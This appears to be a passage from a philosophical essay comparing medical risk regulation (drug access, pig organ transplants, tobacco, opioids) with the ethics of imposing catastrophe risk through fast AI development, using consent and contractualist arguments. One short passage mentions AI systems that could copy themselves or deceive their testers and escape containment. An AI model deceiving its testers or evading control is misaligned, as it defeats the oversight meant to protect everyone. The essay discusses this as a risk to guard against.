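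Early access can also make it impossible to find out whether a treatment works, because few patients will risk getting a placebo in a trial if they can get the treatment elsewhere. In the 1990s tens of thousands of women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of bone marrow or blood stem cells, mostly outside randomised trials. Many doctors and patients were convinced it saved lives, and recruitment for the trials was slow. When results arrived in 1999, most trials showed no survival benefit, and investigators later found that the main favourable one was fraudulent. The treatment was gruelling and killed some of the women.

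This objection is about harm to future patients, not about protecting current patients from themselves. It also does not apply in every case. Someone too ill to join a trial does not harm the trial by using the drug, which is why both expanded access and the Right to Try Act give priority to such people. Use outside a trial also does little harm to the trial once it is full.

Finally, companies pay for much of the evidence about what patients want. *Are Adults More Averse to Treatment Risks for Their Children* lists Steven Hass, a co-author of the Crohn's survey by Johnson and colleagues, as a director at Elan, which distributed natalizumab. Elan stood to gain if patients seemed willing to accept the risk of PML. That is a reason to check the survey's methods and repeat it independently, but companies also pay for most clinical trials, and the FDA does not ignore those. Even if every such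 survey were biased, that would not mean patients should have less choice.

### The cost of delay

All of these arguments need to account for the people who suffer while regulators wait for better evidence. People who die because an official delayed a drug that works are usually impossible to identify, since nobody knows which patients it would have saved, whereas someone killed by an approved drug has a name and a grieving family. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to be too cautious.

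About 7,000 patients had taken natalizumab before its withdrawal, and it stayed off the market for about 15 months. If each of them had 0.3 more relapses a year on other treatments than on natalizumab, the interruption would have caused about 2,600 extra relapses. At a yearly PML risk of 0.05%, it would have prevented about four infections. The patients who wanted the drug back had a serious case, although officials could not yet rule out a much higher PML risk.

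Those patients were unusually able to make their case because they had already taken the drug and could describe life with and without it. People who would benefit from a new drug have no such experience and may not be ill yet. Where patients are well organised, as in Duchenne, officials can face as much pressure to approve as to refuse. The approvals of eteplirsen and Elevidys suggest the FDA does not always err on the side of caution.

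Delaying a drug causes deaths only if the drug works. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so patients given early access to all of them would mostly get drugs that do not help. The case for speed is much stronger once a trial has shown a large benefit and further waiting would mainly refine the estimate of a side effect that patients have already said they would accept.

### The regulator judges the facts

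Deference worked fairly well with natalizumab. Patients knew the disease firsthand and knew what fewer relapses were worth to them. The FDA estimated the danger, restricted who could take the drug and required the monitoring that later revealed who was most at risk. It could have refused, or withdrawn the drug again if the risk had risen too far. Temple expected fewer people to need to take the risk as gentler treatments became available, even if patients' tolerance for it stayed the same.

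Eteplirsen is a worse model because, despite the hope and public pressure surrounding it, whether the drug worked was a scientific question that patients' preferences could not settle. A regulator can respect patients' high tolerance for risk by approving a drug with a smaller margin of safety, but their willingness to take it is not evidence that it works. The FDA describes patients as experts in the experience of their disease, but it decides for itself whether the benefits outweigh the risks for patients as a group.

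## Treatments that put other people at risk

Some treatments endanger people other than the patient, unlike natalizumab and Elevidys, which killed some of the people who took them but put no one else at risk. The closest medical parallel to AI is xenotransplantation, which means transplanting animal cells or organs into people, because it might give a dying patient years of life while exposing strangers to a new disease.

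Surgeons turned to animal organs because they had too few human ones. In 2001, 13 Americans died each day waiting for a transplant.

### How a pig virus could reach the public

The U.S. Public Health Service's *PHS Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2001) explains how a transplant from an animal could spread infection. The transplant carries living animal cells past the skin and other barriers that normally keep animal microbes out. The recipient also takes drugs that weaken the immune system to prevent it from rejecting the organ, which makes it easier for a virus to take hold. If the virus adapted to human cells, the recipient might pass it to a sexual partner, or to a nurse through an accidental needle stick, and either of them might infect others.

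A virus that caused no symptoms for years would be especially dangerous. People with HIV infected others long before falling ill, and scientists took several years to identify the virus after AIDS appeared.

Farmers can keep most pig viruses out of a herd by testing the animals and raising them in clean conditions, but not porcine endogenous retroviruses (PERVs). Every pig carries PERVs in its own DNA, in up to 60 copies, according to *Neutralizing Antibodies Against the Porcine Endogenous Retroviruses (PERVs)*. In 1997 researchers showed that PERVs could infect human cells in the laboratory. Human blood serum can destroy the virus, but it becomes resistant after passing through human cells once.

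On 16 October 1997 the FDA halted all American trials that used pig tissue. To resume, companies had to develop tests for the virus in the tissue and the patients, and tell patients about the danger.

Nobody knew how likely an outbreak was, but even a tiny chance could matter. Suppose a trial gives 50 patients five more years each, or 250 years in total. Suppose it also has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people, each with 30 years left to live. The expected loss is 300 years, which is more than the patients gain. But each patient's own chance of dying in that pandemic is only about one in a billion, so a patient deciding only for themselves would ignore it. The trial might still be worthwhile if it led to a treatment for thousands of later patients.

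### The call for a moratorium

In *Uncertainty in xenotransplantation* (1998), Bach, Fishman and colleagues called for a moratorium on all human xenotransplantation. Fritz Bach, a transplant surgeon, also argued for it that January at a conference held by three US health agencies. He and his colleagues described xenotransplantation as the reverse of vaccination, because an animal organ may help its recipient but puts the population at risk, while a vaccine protects the population and occasionally harms the person who receives it.

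Bach argued that the public therefore needed some way to consent to the risk, and that educating people about it was not enough. He and his colleagues wanted a public debate over whether xenotransplantation was in society's interest, and a national body to regulate it if the moratorium ever ended.

Their opponents mostly accepted that the danger was real. Seachrist reported that Daniel Salomon, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute, told the conference he agreed with everything in the paper except its conclusion. Salomon thought that public discussion could continue without a moratorium and that Bach's group had ignored the public work already done. *Xenotransplantation-caution, but no moratorium* (Sachs, Colvin and colleagues, 1998) took a similar position.

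The best argument against a moratorium was that small trials could reveal what laboratory work could not. An FDA advisory panel had concluded in December 1997 that some trials could continue while researchers studied the danger in animals and in patients they had already treated. Bach could reply that even a small trial exposes the public to risk before anyone has asked the public about it. But treating a few closely watched patients would create much less risk than widespread use, and a complete halt would leave some of the uncertainty unresolved indefinitely.

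Bach made claims about both the danger of pig viruses spreading between people and who had the right to expose the public to that possibility. Trials could help resolve only the question of danger.

The FDA chose a middle course and let trials resume one at a time. Diacrin, for example, could again transplant pig nerve cells into people with Parkinson's disease. *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion* puts the suspension at five months. The suspension probably caused few deaths, because the human immune system still destroyed pig organs too quickly for them to keep anyone alive for long.

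A halt in one country could not protect that country from a virus that emerged in another. Hawthorne, Pierson and colleagues (2025), in *International Xenotransplantation Association (IXA) Position Paper*, report that an international registry recorded 29 clinical projects in 12 countries from 1995 to 2010. Nine of those countries lacked rules that met World Health Organization guidelines. In Mexico, adolescents received pig cells when the country had no rules on xenotransplantation. The registry does not show whether the American halt pushed any of this work abroad.

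### Rules for pigs, patients and their contacts

The 2001 guideline recommended that transplant animals come from closed, regularly tested herds. It also called for hospitals to monitor recipients for life and to keep their medical records and samples for 50 years, in case a disease appeared decades later. It recommended that recipients not donate blood and that they teach their partners and other close contacts how to reduce the risk of infection.

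Regulators were stricter about baboons and other primates. Scientists had found baboon cells carrying several viruses in people who had received baboon livers, and 44 virologists opposed using primates as donors. The FDA told researchers not to propose such transplants until they knew much more about the risks. A patient dying of heart failure might have accepted a baboon's heart, but the FDA would not allow it while the danger to other people was so uncertain.

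The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Xenotransplantation, which advised the US government, also considered whether doctors should obtain consent from people close to the patient. Its draft report, *Informed Consent in Clinical Research Involving Xenotransplantation* (2004), found no basis in US law for doing so unless those people were part of the study. It would also be difficult in practice, because a recipient may have a new partner five years after the operation, and asking for the partner's consent would reveal private medical information.

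Getting consent from the whole community was even harder, because a virus can cross continents and nobody could say who belonged to the community or how it would consent. The committee instead recommended public meetings and continuing discussion. That gave people a chance to object, but it was much less than the public consent Bach had wanted.

Monitoring conflicts with the usual right to leave a medical study at any time. The committee thought states could quarantine an infected recipient who endangered others, but probably could not force a healthy one to attend check-ups. Denner (2026), in *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?*, argues that this problem hardly arises in practice, since recipients who stop seeing their doctors and taking their drugs will lose the organ and die. The argument is weaker for kidneys than for hearts, because someone whose pig kidney fails can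 return to dialysis. That person would have less reason to keep attending check-ups, even though the committee wanted monitoring to continue after surgeons removed an organ.

### What later transplants showed

Early studies found no sign that PERVs had infected patients. The largest, published in 1999, tested 160 people from several countries who had been in contact with living pig tissue. Finding no infections in 160 people is statistically consistent with a risk of up to about 1.9% per patient. That was reassuring for a small trial, but at that upper limit, 4,000 transplants a year would lead to about 75 infections. Many of the 160 also had only brief contact with pig tissue, while a transplanted organ may stay in the body for years.

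Later results have been reassuring too. Hawthorne and colleagues report no PERV infections in 30 patients who received insulin-producing pig cells, 22 in China and eight in Argentina. In 2024, the first living person to receive a gene-edited pig kidney died 52 days after the transplant, apparently of a heart problem. Tests found no infection from the pig.

In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland gave a man the first gene-edited pig heart. The heart carried a different pig virus, porcine cytomegalovirus, which contributed to his death. According to Denner, this virus does not infect human cells, so it could damage the transplanted heart without spreading to other people. He adds that the team missed it because they used an unsuitable test, although better ones had existed since 2016. A known virus got through despite more than two decades of guidance on screening.

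So far the harm has been to recipients, and much of it has come from organ rejection or the drugs that prevent it. *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation* (Eisenson, Seizilles de Mazancourt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 53-year-old woman whose doctors reduced her immune-suppressing drugs because she kept getting serious infections. Her body then rejected the pig kidney, and surgeons removed it 130 days after the transplant.

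Other patients have done better. Tim Andrews lived without dialysis for 271 days on a pig kidney and then received a human one (Kuta, *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive*, 2026). In November, The Biotech Times reported that another patient had passed a year with a pig kidney (*Eledon's tegoprubart anchors record one-year pig kidney survival*, 2026).

Formal trials of gene-edited pig organs have begun. Fovargue (2025), in *Governance, Regulation and Public Trust in Xenotransplantation*, describes two that the FDA approved. The kidney trial starts with six patients, then pauses for a committee to review the results before expanding to as many as 50. In the other trial, a pig liver outside the body filters the patient's blood. Reviewers examine the safety data after the first two patients and again after the next two, and the trial may then grow to 20.

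The FDA has not yet approved pig organs for general use. United Therapeutics, the company behind the kidney trial, has already opened a third facility, in Texas, which will produce organs commercially if the FDA approves them, according to *This company pioneered transplants with genetically modified pig organs* (Adkison, 2026).

The public debate that Bach wanted has mostly not happened. Hawthorne and colleagues, who support xenotransplantation, admit that nobody has consulted the public systematically. Eisenson and colleagues cite a survey in which 78% of 522 kidney patients supported pig kidney transplants as a future option, but those patients might benefit from one. Kögel and Marckmann (2020), in *Xenotransplantation challenges us as a society*, came closer to consulting the general public by bringing a group of citizens in Germany together for three weekends. The citizens concluded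 that the benefits outweighed the risks if regulation was strict. This suggests that informed people may accept a small risk for the sake of patients, but the citizens had no power to decide and could not consent for anyone else.

### Tobacco: adding up users and non-users

US tobacco law requires the FDA to consider effects on non-users. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could not regulate tobacco under the laws for drugs and devices. Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009, but replaced the "safe and effective" standard, which cigarettes could never meet. Tobacco regulation must instead be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a test that covers the whole population. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2022) explains that the FDA must consider whether a decision makes current users more likely to quit and non-users more likely to start.

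Suppose a new e-cigarette would lead 10,000 smokers to switch, each gaining six years of life, and 40,000 teenagers to take up vaping, each losing one. The population would gain 60,000 years and lose 40,000, so the FDA could approve the product. If 80,000 teenagers took it up, the FDA would reject it, and smokers would go without something that could have helped them. In 2025 the Supreme Court largely sided with the FDA after it refused to authorise fruit- and dessert-flavoured vaping liquids because their makers had not shown that the benefits to adult smokers outweighed the risk of attracting young people.

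*What Is Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health* (2020) argues that the tobacco standard concerns only the health of the population as a whole. The FDA may consider the effects on particular groups, but those effects do not determine whether a decision meets the standard. A large enough gain for smokers can therefore outweigh any harm to non-users. The standard requires officials to take the risk to the public into account, but not to get the public's consent, as Bach wanted.

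### Opioids: a proposal the FDA partly adopted

Opioid painkillers help many patients, but family members, thieves and people who buy the pills illegally can also become addicted or die. In July 2017, the manufacturer of one such drug, Opana ER, withdrew it at the FDA's request after people in southern Indiana injected it with shared needles, causing an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C.

The FDA had generally judged opioids as it judged other drugs. It asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, for a formal way to weigh the effects on society as well as on patients. Their report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), concluded that the FDA should treat opioids differently from other drugs and give public health more weight both before and after approval. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that the Academies' committee wanted the FDA to consider effects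 on families, crime and the demand for heroin.

The idea raised a legal problem because drug law lacked a population test like the one for tobacco. *Implementing a Public Health Perspective in FDA Drug Regulation* (Zettler, Riley and Kesselheim, 2018) examines how far the FDA may consider the behaviour of doctors and patients that contributes to the epidemic when deciding whether to approve an opioid.

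The FDA's leaders welcomed the proposal. In July 2017 they outlined a similar framework and set up a committee on opioid policy, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *New Research Framework Proposed*. In 2019 the agency issued draft guidance under which it would consider misuse, overdose and accidental exposure among people other than the patient. The guidance put much of the principle into practice, but it was non-binding and did not replace the ordinary standard for approving drugs.

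The FDA could also limit the danger without refusing a drug. In 2018 it approved Dsuvia, a very strong opioid tablet, despite warnings that people would steal and misuse it. The agency allowed its use only in supervised medical settings such as hospitals, so patients could not take the tablets home.

### What the medical cases imply for AI

| | Pig organs | Tobacco products | Opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
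| Who gains | Recipients, and later patients if trials succeed | Smokers who switch to something less harmful | Patients in pain |
| Who else bears the risk | Close contacts, medical staff and possibly the world | Non-users who start, and people exposed to smoke | Relatives, people who misuse the drug and their communities |
| Who was asked | Patients gave consent; the public could comment on the rules | The public could comment on proposed rules | Experts and the public could comment; other people at risk gave no consent |
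| Could anyone contain or reverse the exposure? | Probably, if doctors found an infection early | Partly, by withdrawing a product, though addiction may remain | Partly, through restrictions or withdrawal, but not after a death |
| Who decided | The FDA, with local review boards for trials | The FDA, under a standard set by Congress | The FDA |

These cases support the view that Irene's consent makes the risk to her acceptable, but not the risk to Sam. American regulators applied the same principle when they refused to consider transplanting baboon organs, even if a dying patient consented.

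The cases do not support giving Sam a veto, since the FDA allowed pig organ trials without asking everyone a virus might infect. It relied on public rules, close monitoring and its power to stop a trial. An AI developer citing this precedent would need comparable safeguards and an outside body with the power to halt its work.

Even then, the precedent would be weak because the risks differ so much in size. HIV, the main example of what people feared from xenotransplantation, has killed more than 40 million people. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, and Hubinger puts the chance of that within a decade above 10%. No regulator has approved a medical trial with a comparable risk to people outside the trial.

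Trials of pig organ transplants can also begin with a handful of patients, whom doctors can test for infection and, if necessary, isolate. AI developers can test a system in the laboratory and release it to a few users first, but they may not be able to contain a system that can copy itself or deceive its testers. Early transplants are a fairly good guide to later ones because the organs are much alike, whereas a much more capable AI system may behave differently from those already tested.

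The FDA's 1997 halt had the clear purpose of developing tests for a known virus. A pause in AI would be easier to justify, and easier to end, if developers knew which test a system had to pass. No test can yet reliably show that a system much more capable than people would remain under human control.

One difference between AI and pig kidney transplants favours faster AI development. Someone who never needs a transplant gets little from a pig kidney programme in return for the risk, but Sam may eventually benefit from medicines that AI helps to discover. So he has some reason to accept a risk from AI that he would not accept from somebody else's transplant, though at his age he could still do better by waiting.

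## Consent and the ethics of imposing risk

The transplant surgeon Fritz Bach wanted the public to consent before doctors exposed it to pig viruses. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes a similar demand of AI companies in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a family in a taxi that reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to rise. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, and any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

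Häggström compares the taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but the risk falls on eight billion people instead of four. Unlike the taxi passengers, they were not asked first, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 was not necessarily right just because no catastrophe followed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes an engineer who does not reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, although the bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Most people would think she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

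### The argument step by step

The argument from consent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious chance of death without their consent.
2. Frontier AI development exposes everyone to a serious chance of death.
3. Most people have not consented to this.
4. Frontier AI development, as companies now pursue it, is therefore wrong.

The third premise is the easiest to defend. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to a risk of extinction. Voters have elected governments that let AI companies proceed, but Häggström argues that democratic consent would require well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk was a central issue. Most of the people at risk also cannot vote in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

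The second premise is mainly about future systems, since METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. If Hubinger's estimate of the danger is right, the premise is true of the work as a whole. Häggström, who also puts the risk in double digits, thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it.

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence for not mentioning consent. Häggström argues that at least "a solid majority of the world's population" should agree to superintelligence before anyone builds it. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculations reflect what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question mad. He considers it paternalistic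 to override them on the grounds that a longer life expectancy is in their true interest, and he rejects such paternalism when it could mean a 95% chance that everyone dies.

That 95% comes from the extreme end of Bostrom's results, and Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about ordinary people. His complaint about consent would be decisive against a policy of launching as soon as the calculations favoured it. It is weaker against the calculations themselves, since a doctor can work out that surgery would probably lengthen a patient's life before asking whether the patient wants it. Bostrom says his results do not by themselves imply a policy, but Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of avoiding responsibility.

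### Why everyone cannot have a veto

The first premise is the hardest to defend. In medicine, a patient can refuse a treatment that every expert recommends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes this right as a veto. Hansson considers what would happen if everyone had a veto over the risks that others impose on them, and calls the result "a society of stalemates". A woman could forbid strangers to drive in her town, because each car slightly raises her chance of dying in an accident. Her neighbour could forbid her to heat her house with coal, because the smoke might damage his lungs. Air travel would end too, because planes occasionally crash on people on the ground.

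In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about moral theories that prohibit adding up harms to different people. She argues that some of their principles would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary activities that put others at some risk.

One solution is to require consent only above a certain probability of harm, but it is hard to say where to set the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) discusses a problem the philosopher Robert Nozick raised. If a theory holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, it has no obvious basis for allowing small risks. The limit has to come from something else, such as the benefits of the activity.

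AI developers gain little from this uncertainty. Hansson reports that most proposed limits for a risk of death are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that few exceed one in 10,000. A 10% risk of catastrophe is 1,000 times as high as one in 10,000. In the example of Irene and Sam, a year's delay removes two percentage points of risk, which is still 200 times as high.

A risk limit for each model would also let the total risk grow. Häggström points out that if a risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next and for every rival's releases. If each release carried a 1% risk of catastrophe, 69 releases would make a catastrophe more likely than not.

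Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress. He also cites Hansson's view that anything less is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic politics, but this considerably weakens the original premise. If most of the world voted for the faster course and Sam voted against it, the vote might give someone the authority to proceed, but Sam would still face a risk he had not consented to.

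Taken strictly, the premise is also a reason to stop until people agree, which is a different conclusion from the one many advocates of a slower pace want. In the example, a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If it is wrong to impose a 10% risk on Sam without consent, it is also wrong to impose an 8% risk. The premise therefore does not help anyone choose between a delay of one year and a delay of two.

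Some philosophers replace actual consent with what people would agree to if they did not know who they would be. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the arrangement with the highest expected benefit. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, because they would not know how likely they were to end up in it. Hansson objects that nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to risk would agree on one rule. If he is right, cautious and bold people would still disagree even if they did not know who they would be.

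### Is AI a fair exchange of risks?

Hansson thinks people have a right not to face risks imposed by others, but he allows exceptions. To define them, he starts with a simple rule and corrects its faults.

| Nobody should face a risk unless… | Problem with the rule |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit outweighs it | All of the benefit could go to other people |
| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | It would stop all traffic, since other people's driving rarely benefits her |
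| she gains from it, or shares the same risk with others in a system that benefits her | It allows driving, but not exchanges of different risks |
| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | One class could take nearly all of the advantages |
| that system is also equitable | This is Hansson's proposal, which he calls preliminary |

The fourth rule covers cases such as that of a woman who lives near a factory whose products she never uses. She may use the products of another factory, which puts its own neighbours at risk. Hansson adds the fifth because a society could give dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

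Whether AI satisfies Hansson's rule depends partly on what we compare it with. If success would give Sam ten more years, a 10% risk is below his break-even level of 17%, so he is better off than if nobody ever built advanced AI. But he would do even better if developers waited a year, so he can object that the faster course exposes him to extra risk for other people's benefit.

Irene's supporters could reply that Sam will be old one day, and that a general practice of taking some risks for the dying might benefit him over his whole life, much as paying for other people's pensions does. This argument works well for risks that society takes many times and survives, but a catastrophe would end the arrangement before Sam could benefit from it. Hansson makes the related point that luck evens out over many decisions about road safety but can't in the case of a nuclear war.

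Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests classifying people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. The table applies them to the faster course.

| | Bears the risk of catastrophe? | Benefits from speed? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Yes | Yes, through profit and influence | Partly |
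| Irene | Yes, but has little life to lose | Yes, if the cure arrives in time | No |
| Sam | Yes | Very little | No |
| A healthy young person who could not afford the new medicine | Yes | No | No |

An AI catastrophe would kill company leaders as well, whereas a factory owner can live far from his own pollution. That suggests the leaders are sincere when they say the risk is worth taking. But sharing a risk doesn't entitle them to impose it on people who haven't consented, just as a taxi driver isn't entitled to endanger a passenger because he is in the car too.

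Governments could make the exchange fairer by guaranteeing everyone access to the new medicine. This would help the person in the last row more than it would help Sam, whose main objection is that a safer course is available. That objection would be much weaker if a year of safety work would not reduce the risk.

### Does a delay harm the sick?

Irene did not consent to the slower course either. If other people's choice to slow development delays the cure by a year, she will certainly die. Disease and old age kill most of the 63 million people who die each year, so leaving things as they are also needs a defence. If a company needs Sam's consent to risk his life, healthy people who can wait should need Irene's consent to take away her only chance of survival.

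Some opponents of AI regulation argue that a government that stops companies from developing cures harms patients, just as someone would by holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop a life-saving operation. The usual reply is that slowing research withholds a benefit rather than causing harm. A scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure does not harm the people it would have saved, and neither does an agency that refuses to fund the work. By contrast, a factory that gives people cancer does harm them, and they can sue.

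The analogy of a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation complicates both positions. Nobody forced her to stop, yet she clearly harms the patient, so the difference between harming and failing to help cannot depend on force. Her action is so bad probably because she took charge of the patient, who gave up the chance of another surgeon and now has an open wound. An AI company that slows down has not done this to Irene, who is no worse off than if the company had never begun its research.

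The comparison becomes stronger as a cure gets closer. A company that postpones training its next model is like the scientist who retires. A company that already has a system that can produce Irene's cure, but locks the system away for a year of testing, is more like the surgeon who walks out. A government that forbids a willing company to release the cure is more like the gunman. If developers followed Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and pause at the end, the pause would therefore come when it looks most like harming patients. The company could reduce the conflict by releasing the cure but not the system that produced it.

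Even if a delay does harm Irene, it may be justified. If an ambulance driver tried to save a dying patient by driving along a crowded pavement, most people would agree with a police officer who stopped him, even though the patient might die as a result. They would not agree if the only danger were a scratch on a parked car. The officer's justification depends on the risk to the pedestrians, whether or not stopping the ambulance counts as harming the patient. Similarly, a slowdown that leads to Irene's death is justified only if it makes AI substantially safer.

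Irene's death is a stronger objection to a delay than her lack of consent. It is reasonable to require people's consent before putting them in danger, but impossible to require it before every failure to rescue someone. Anyone who buys a new sofa could have spent the money on saving a life, and could not have got permission from everyone they might have saved. Irene's death still matters even though nobody needed her permission, so defenders of a delay have to weigh it against the risk to Sam.

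### Comparing the strongest complaints

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism compares people's claims without giving everyone a veto. It holds that an action is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann's life and sparing any number of people a mild headache. A contractualist saves Ann, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

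Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. On an ex ante view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects, so a 1% chance of death gives them a much weaker complaint than certain death. On an ex post view, it depends on what actually happens to them, and the full harm counts however unlikely it was. Scanlon first held the ex post view but later changed his mind, and he credited the philosopher Johann Frick for the change.

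Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. Frick would choose the second because it is the better bet for every child. An ex post contractualist would have to choose the first, because about 1,000 children would die with the second and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Suikkanen defends an ex post view but agrees that the second vaccine is intuitively the right choice.

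Frick's vaccine is a good bet for everyone, but a faster pace of AI development is a good bet for some people and a bad one for others. Suppose a faster pace raises each ill person's chance of survival by five percentage points and lowers that of eight billion other people by one point each. Both figures include the benefits and the risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that everyone knows who is ill and that every death counts equally.

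| Number of ill people | Strongest individual claim | Ill people saved, on average | Other people killed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ill person: 5 points against 1 | 0.05 | 80 million |
| 63 million | Ill person: 5 points against 1 | 3.15 million | 80 million |
| 1.6 billion | Ill person: 5 points against 1 | 80 million | 80 million |

An ex ante contractualist who compares only individual claims would choose speed even if Irene were the only ill person. Someone who counts expected deaths would choose delay unless more than 1.6 billion people were ill. If 63 million people were ill, about as many as die in a year, choosing speed would kill about 25 people for each one it saved.

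Frick himself does not think individual claims settle such cases. In one of his examples, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner, Gareth, or spend the money on safety, which would cut every other miner's risk of death from 3% to 1%. Gareth has the strongest claim however many other miners there are. With 100 others, the safety work would save about two lives, and Frick would rescue Gareth. With a million, it would save about 20,000, and he concludes that rescuing Gareth would be wrong overall. The abstract of a philosophy talk at the Australian National University contains the stronger claim that contractualists need not cure one sick person when vaccinating others would save more lives.

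Choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths can also seem unfair. In one of Hansson's examples, a repairman can stop a gas leak at a factory but has a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him. Irene's supporters might likewise give extra weight to someone who faces almost certain death. But to justify faster AI development for the sake of 63 million people, they would need to give each ill person about 25 times the weight of a healthy one.

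The result also changes if years of life matter as well as lives. Suppose a cure would give an ill person 20 years and a healthy person has 40 years to lose. Faster development would then give each ill person one more year on average and take 0.4 years from each healthy person. The ill would still have the stronger individual claim, but faster development would increase the total years of life only if more than 3.2 billion people were ill. If the cure gave each ill person less than eight years, the healthy would have the stronger claim.

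### When nobody knows who will be ill

The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone knows who is ill. If people knew how many would be ill but not who, a faster pace would be a good bet for each person only if their chance of being ill exceeded one in six, or 1.6 billion people out of 9.6 billion. Comparing individual prospects would then give the same answer as counting deaths.

Rüger objects to letting this kind of ignorance determine the choice. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and will either shoot one of them dead or injure the other 25, leaving each at 9.5 on a well-being scale from 0 (death) to 10 (full health). If everyone can see that a woman called Zeta is in the fatal box, contractualists will spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected loss is about 0.38 points from the fatal shot and 0.48 from the injuries, so on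 Frick's view the fatal shot is the right choice. Rüger cannot see why someone should die because the boxes are opaque.

The same problem arises with the people who will fall ill in the next few years, whom nobody can yet identify. An ex ante contractualist gives Irene a strong claim to faster development and each of them a weak one, even though a delay may kill them just as surely.

### What an ex post view adds

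An ex post contractualist ignores whether anyone could have identified the victims in advance. On this view, a patient who dies because of a delay and a healthy person who dies in a catastrophe have equally strong complaints. Suikkanen explains that when the strongest complaints are equal, Scanlon's original theory favours the course that leaves fewer people with such a complaint. That course is delay, since about one in twenty ill people would die because of it, while a catastrophe would kill everyone.

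But the answer would be the same if speed added only a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe, because the ex post view does not discount unlikely harms. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma, in which ex post objections make most public policy hard to justify, while ex ante objections may turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The AI gamble is also unusual in how its possible outcomes are distributed. In Frick's vaccine case, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. In the AI case, the 80 million expected deaths come from a 1% chance of eight billion deaths and a 99% chance of none.

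The eight billion people at risk from AI already exist, even though the catastrophe may never happen. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines someone who must either fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists and the box may be empty. A developer might argue that the victims of an AI catastrophe are only hypothetical, but the people at risk are like the person facing the gun.

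Suikkanen proposes that people should be able to object afterwards both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun does not fire, Smith can still complain about the risk. Sam would have the same complaint after a successful launch, even if the new medicine later saved his life. Suikkanen's proposal explains why jumping the bridge is wrong without giving every passer-by a veto over traffic. But he leaves open how much a complaint about risk should count, and shows that different weights can support a wide range of conclusions.

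The theories also differ over what society owes to the losers. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive compensation. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, but a government that slowed AI could fund faster trials and wider access to experimental drugs for people like Irene. She would probably still die, but she would have more reason to reject a delay without that help than one with it.

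## One decision for people with different risk tolerances

A regulator can approve a risky drug and let each patient decide whether to take it, but people cannot each choose their own pace of AI development. Sam can refuse to use AI or to take a medicine it designed, but an AI catastrophe would still kill him. Irene cannot have a faster pace for herself while everyone else waits. Häggström, who is 58, writes that his own chances of living to 65 depend more on Amodei than on almost anyone else.

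### Five rules for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people have to choose between a faster pace and a slower one. The faster pace brings new treatments sooner but adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Two of the 100 are dying and would accept a risk of up to 60%. Another 28 would accept up to 5%, and the other 70 only 0.5%.

| Rule | Result | Faster pace? |
|---|---|---|
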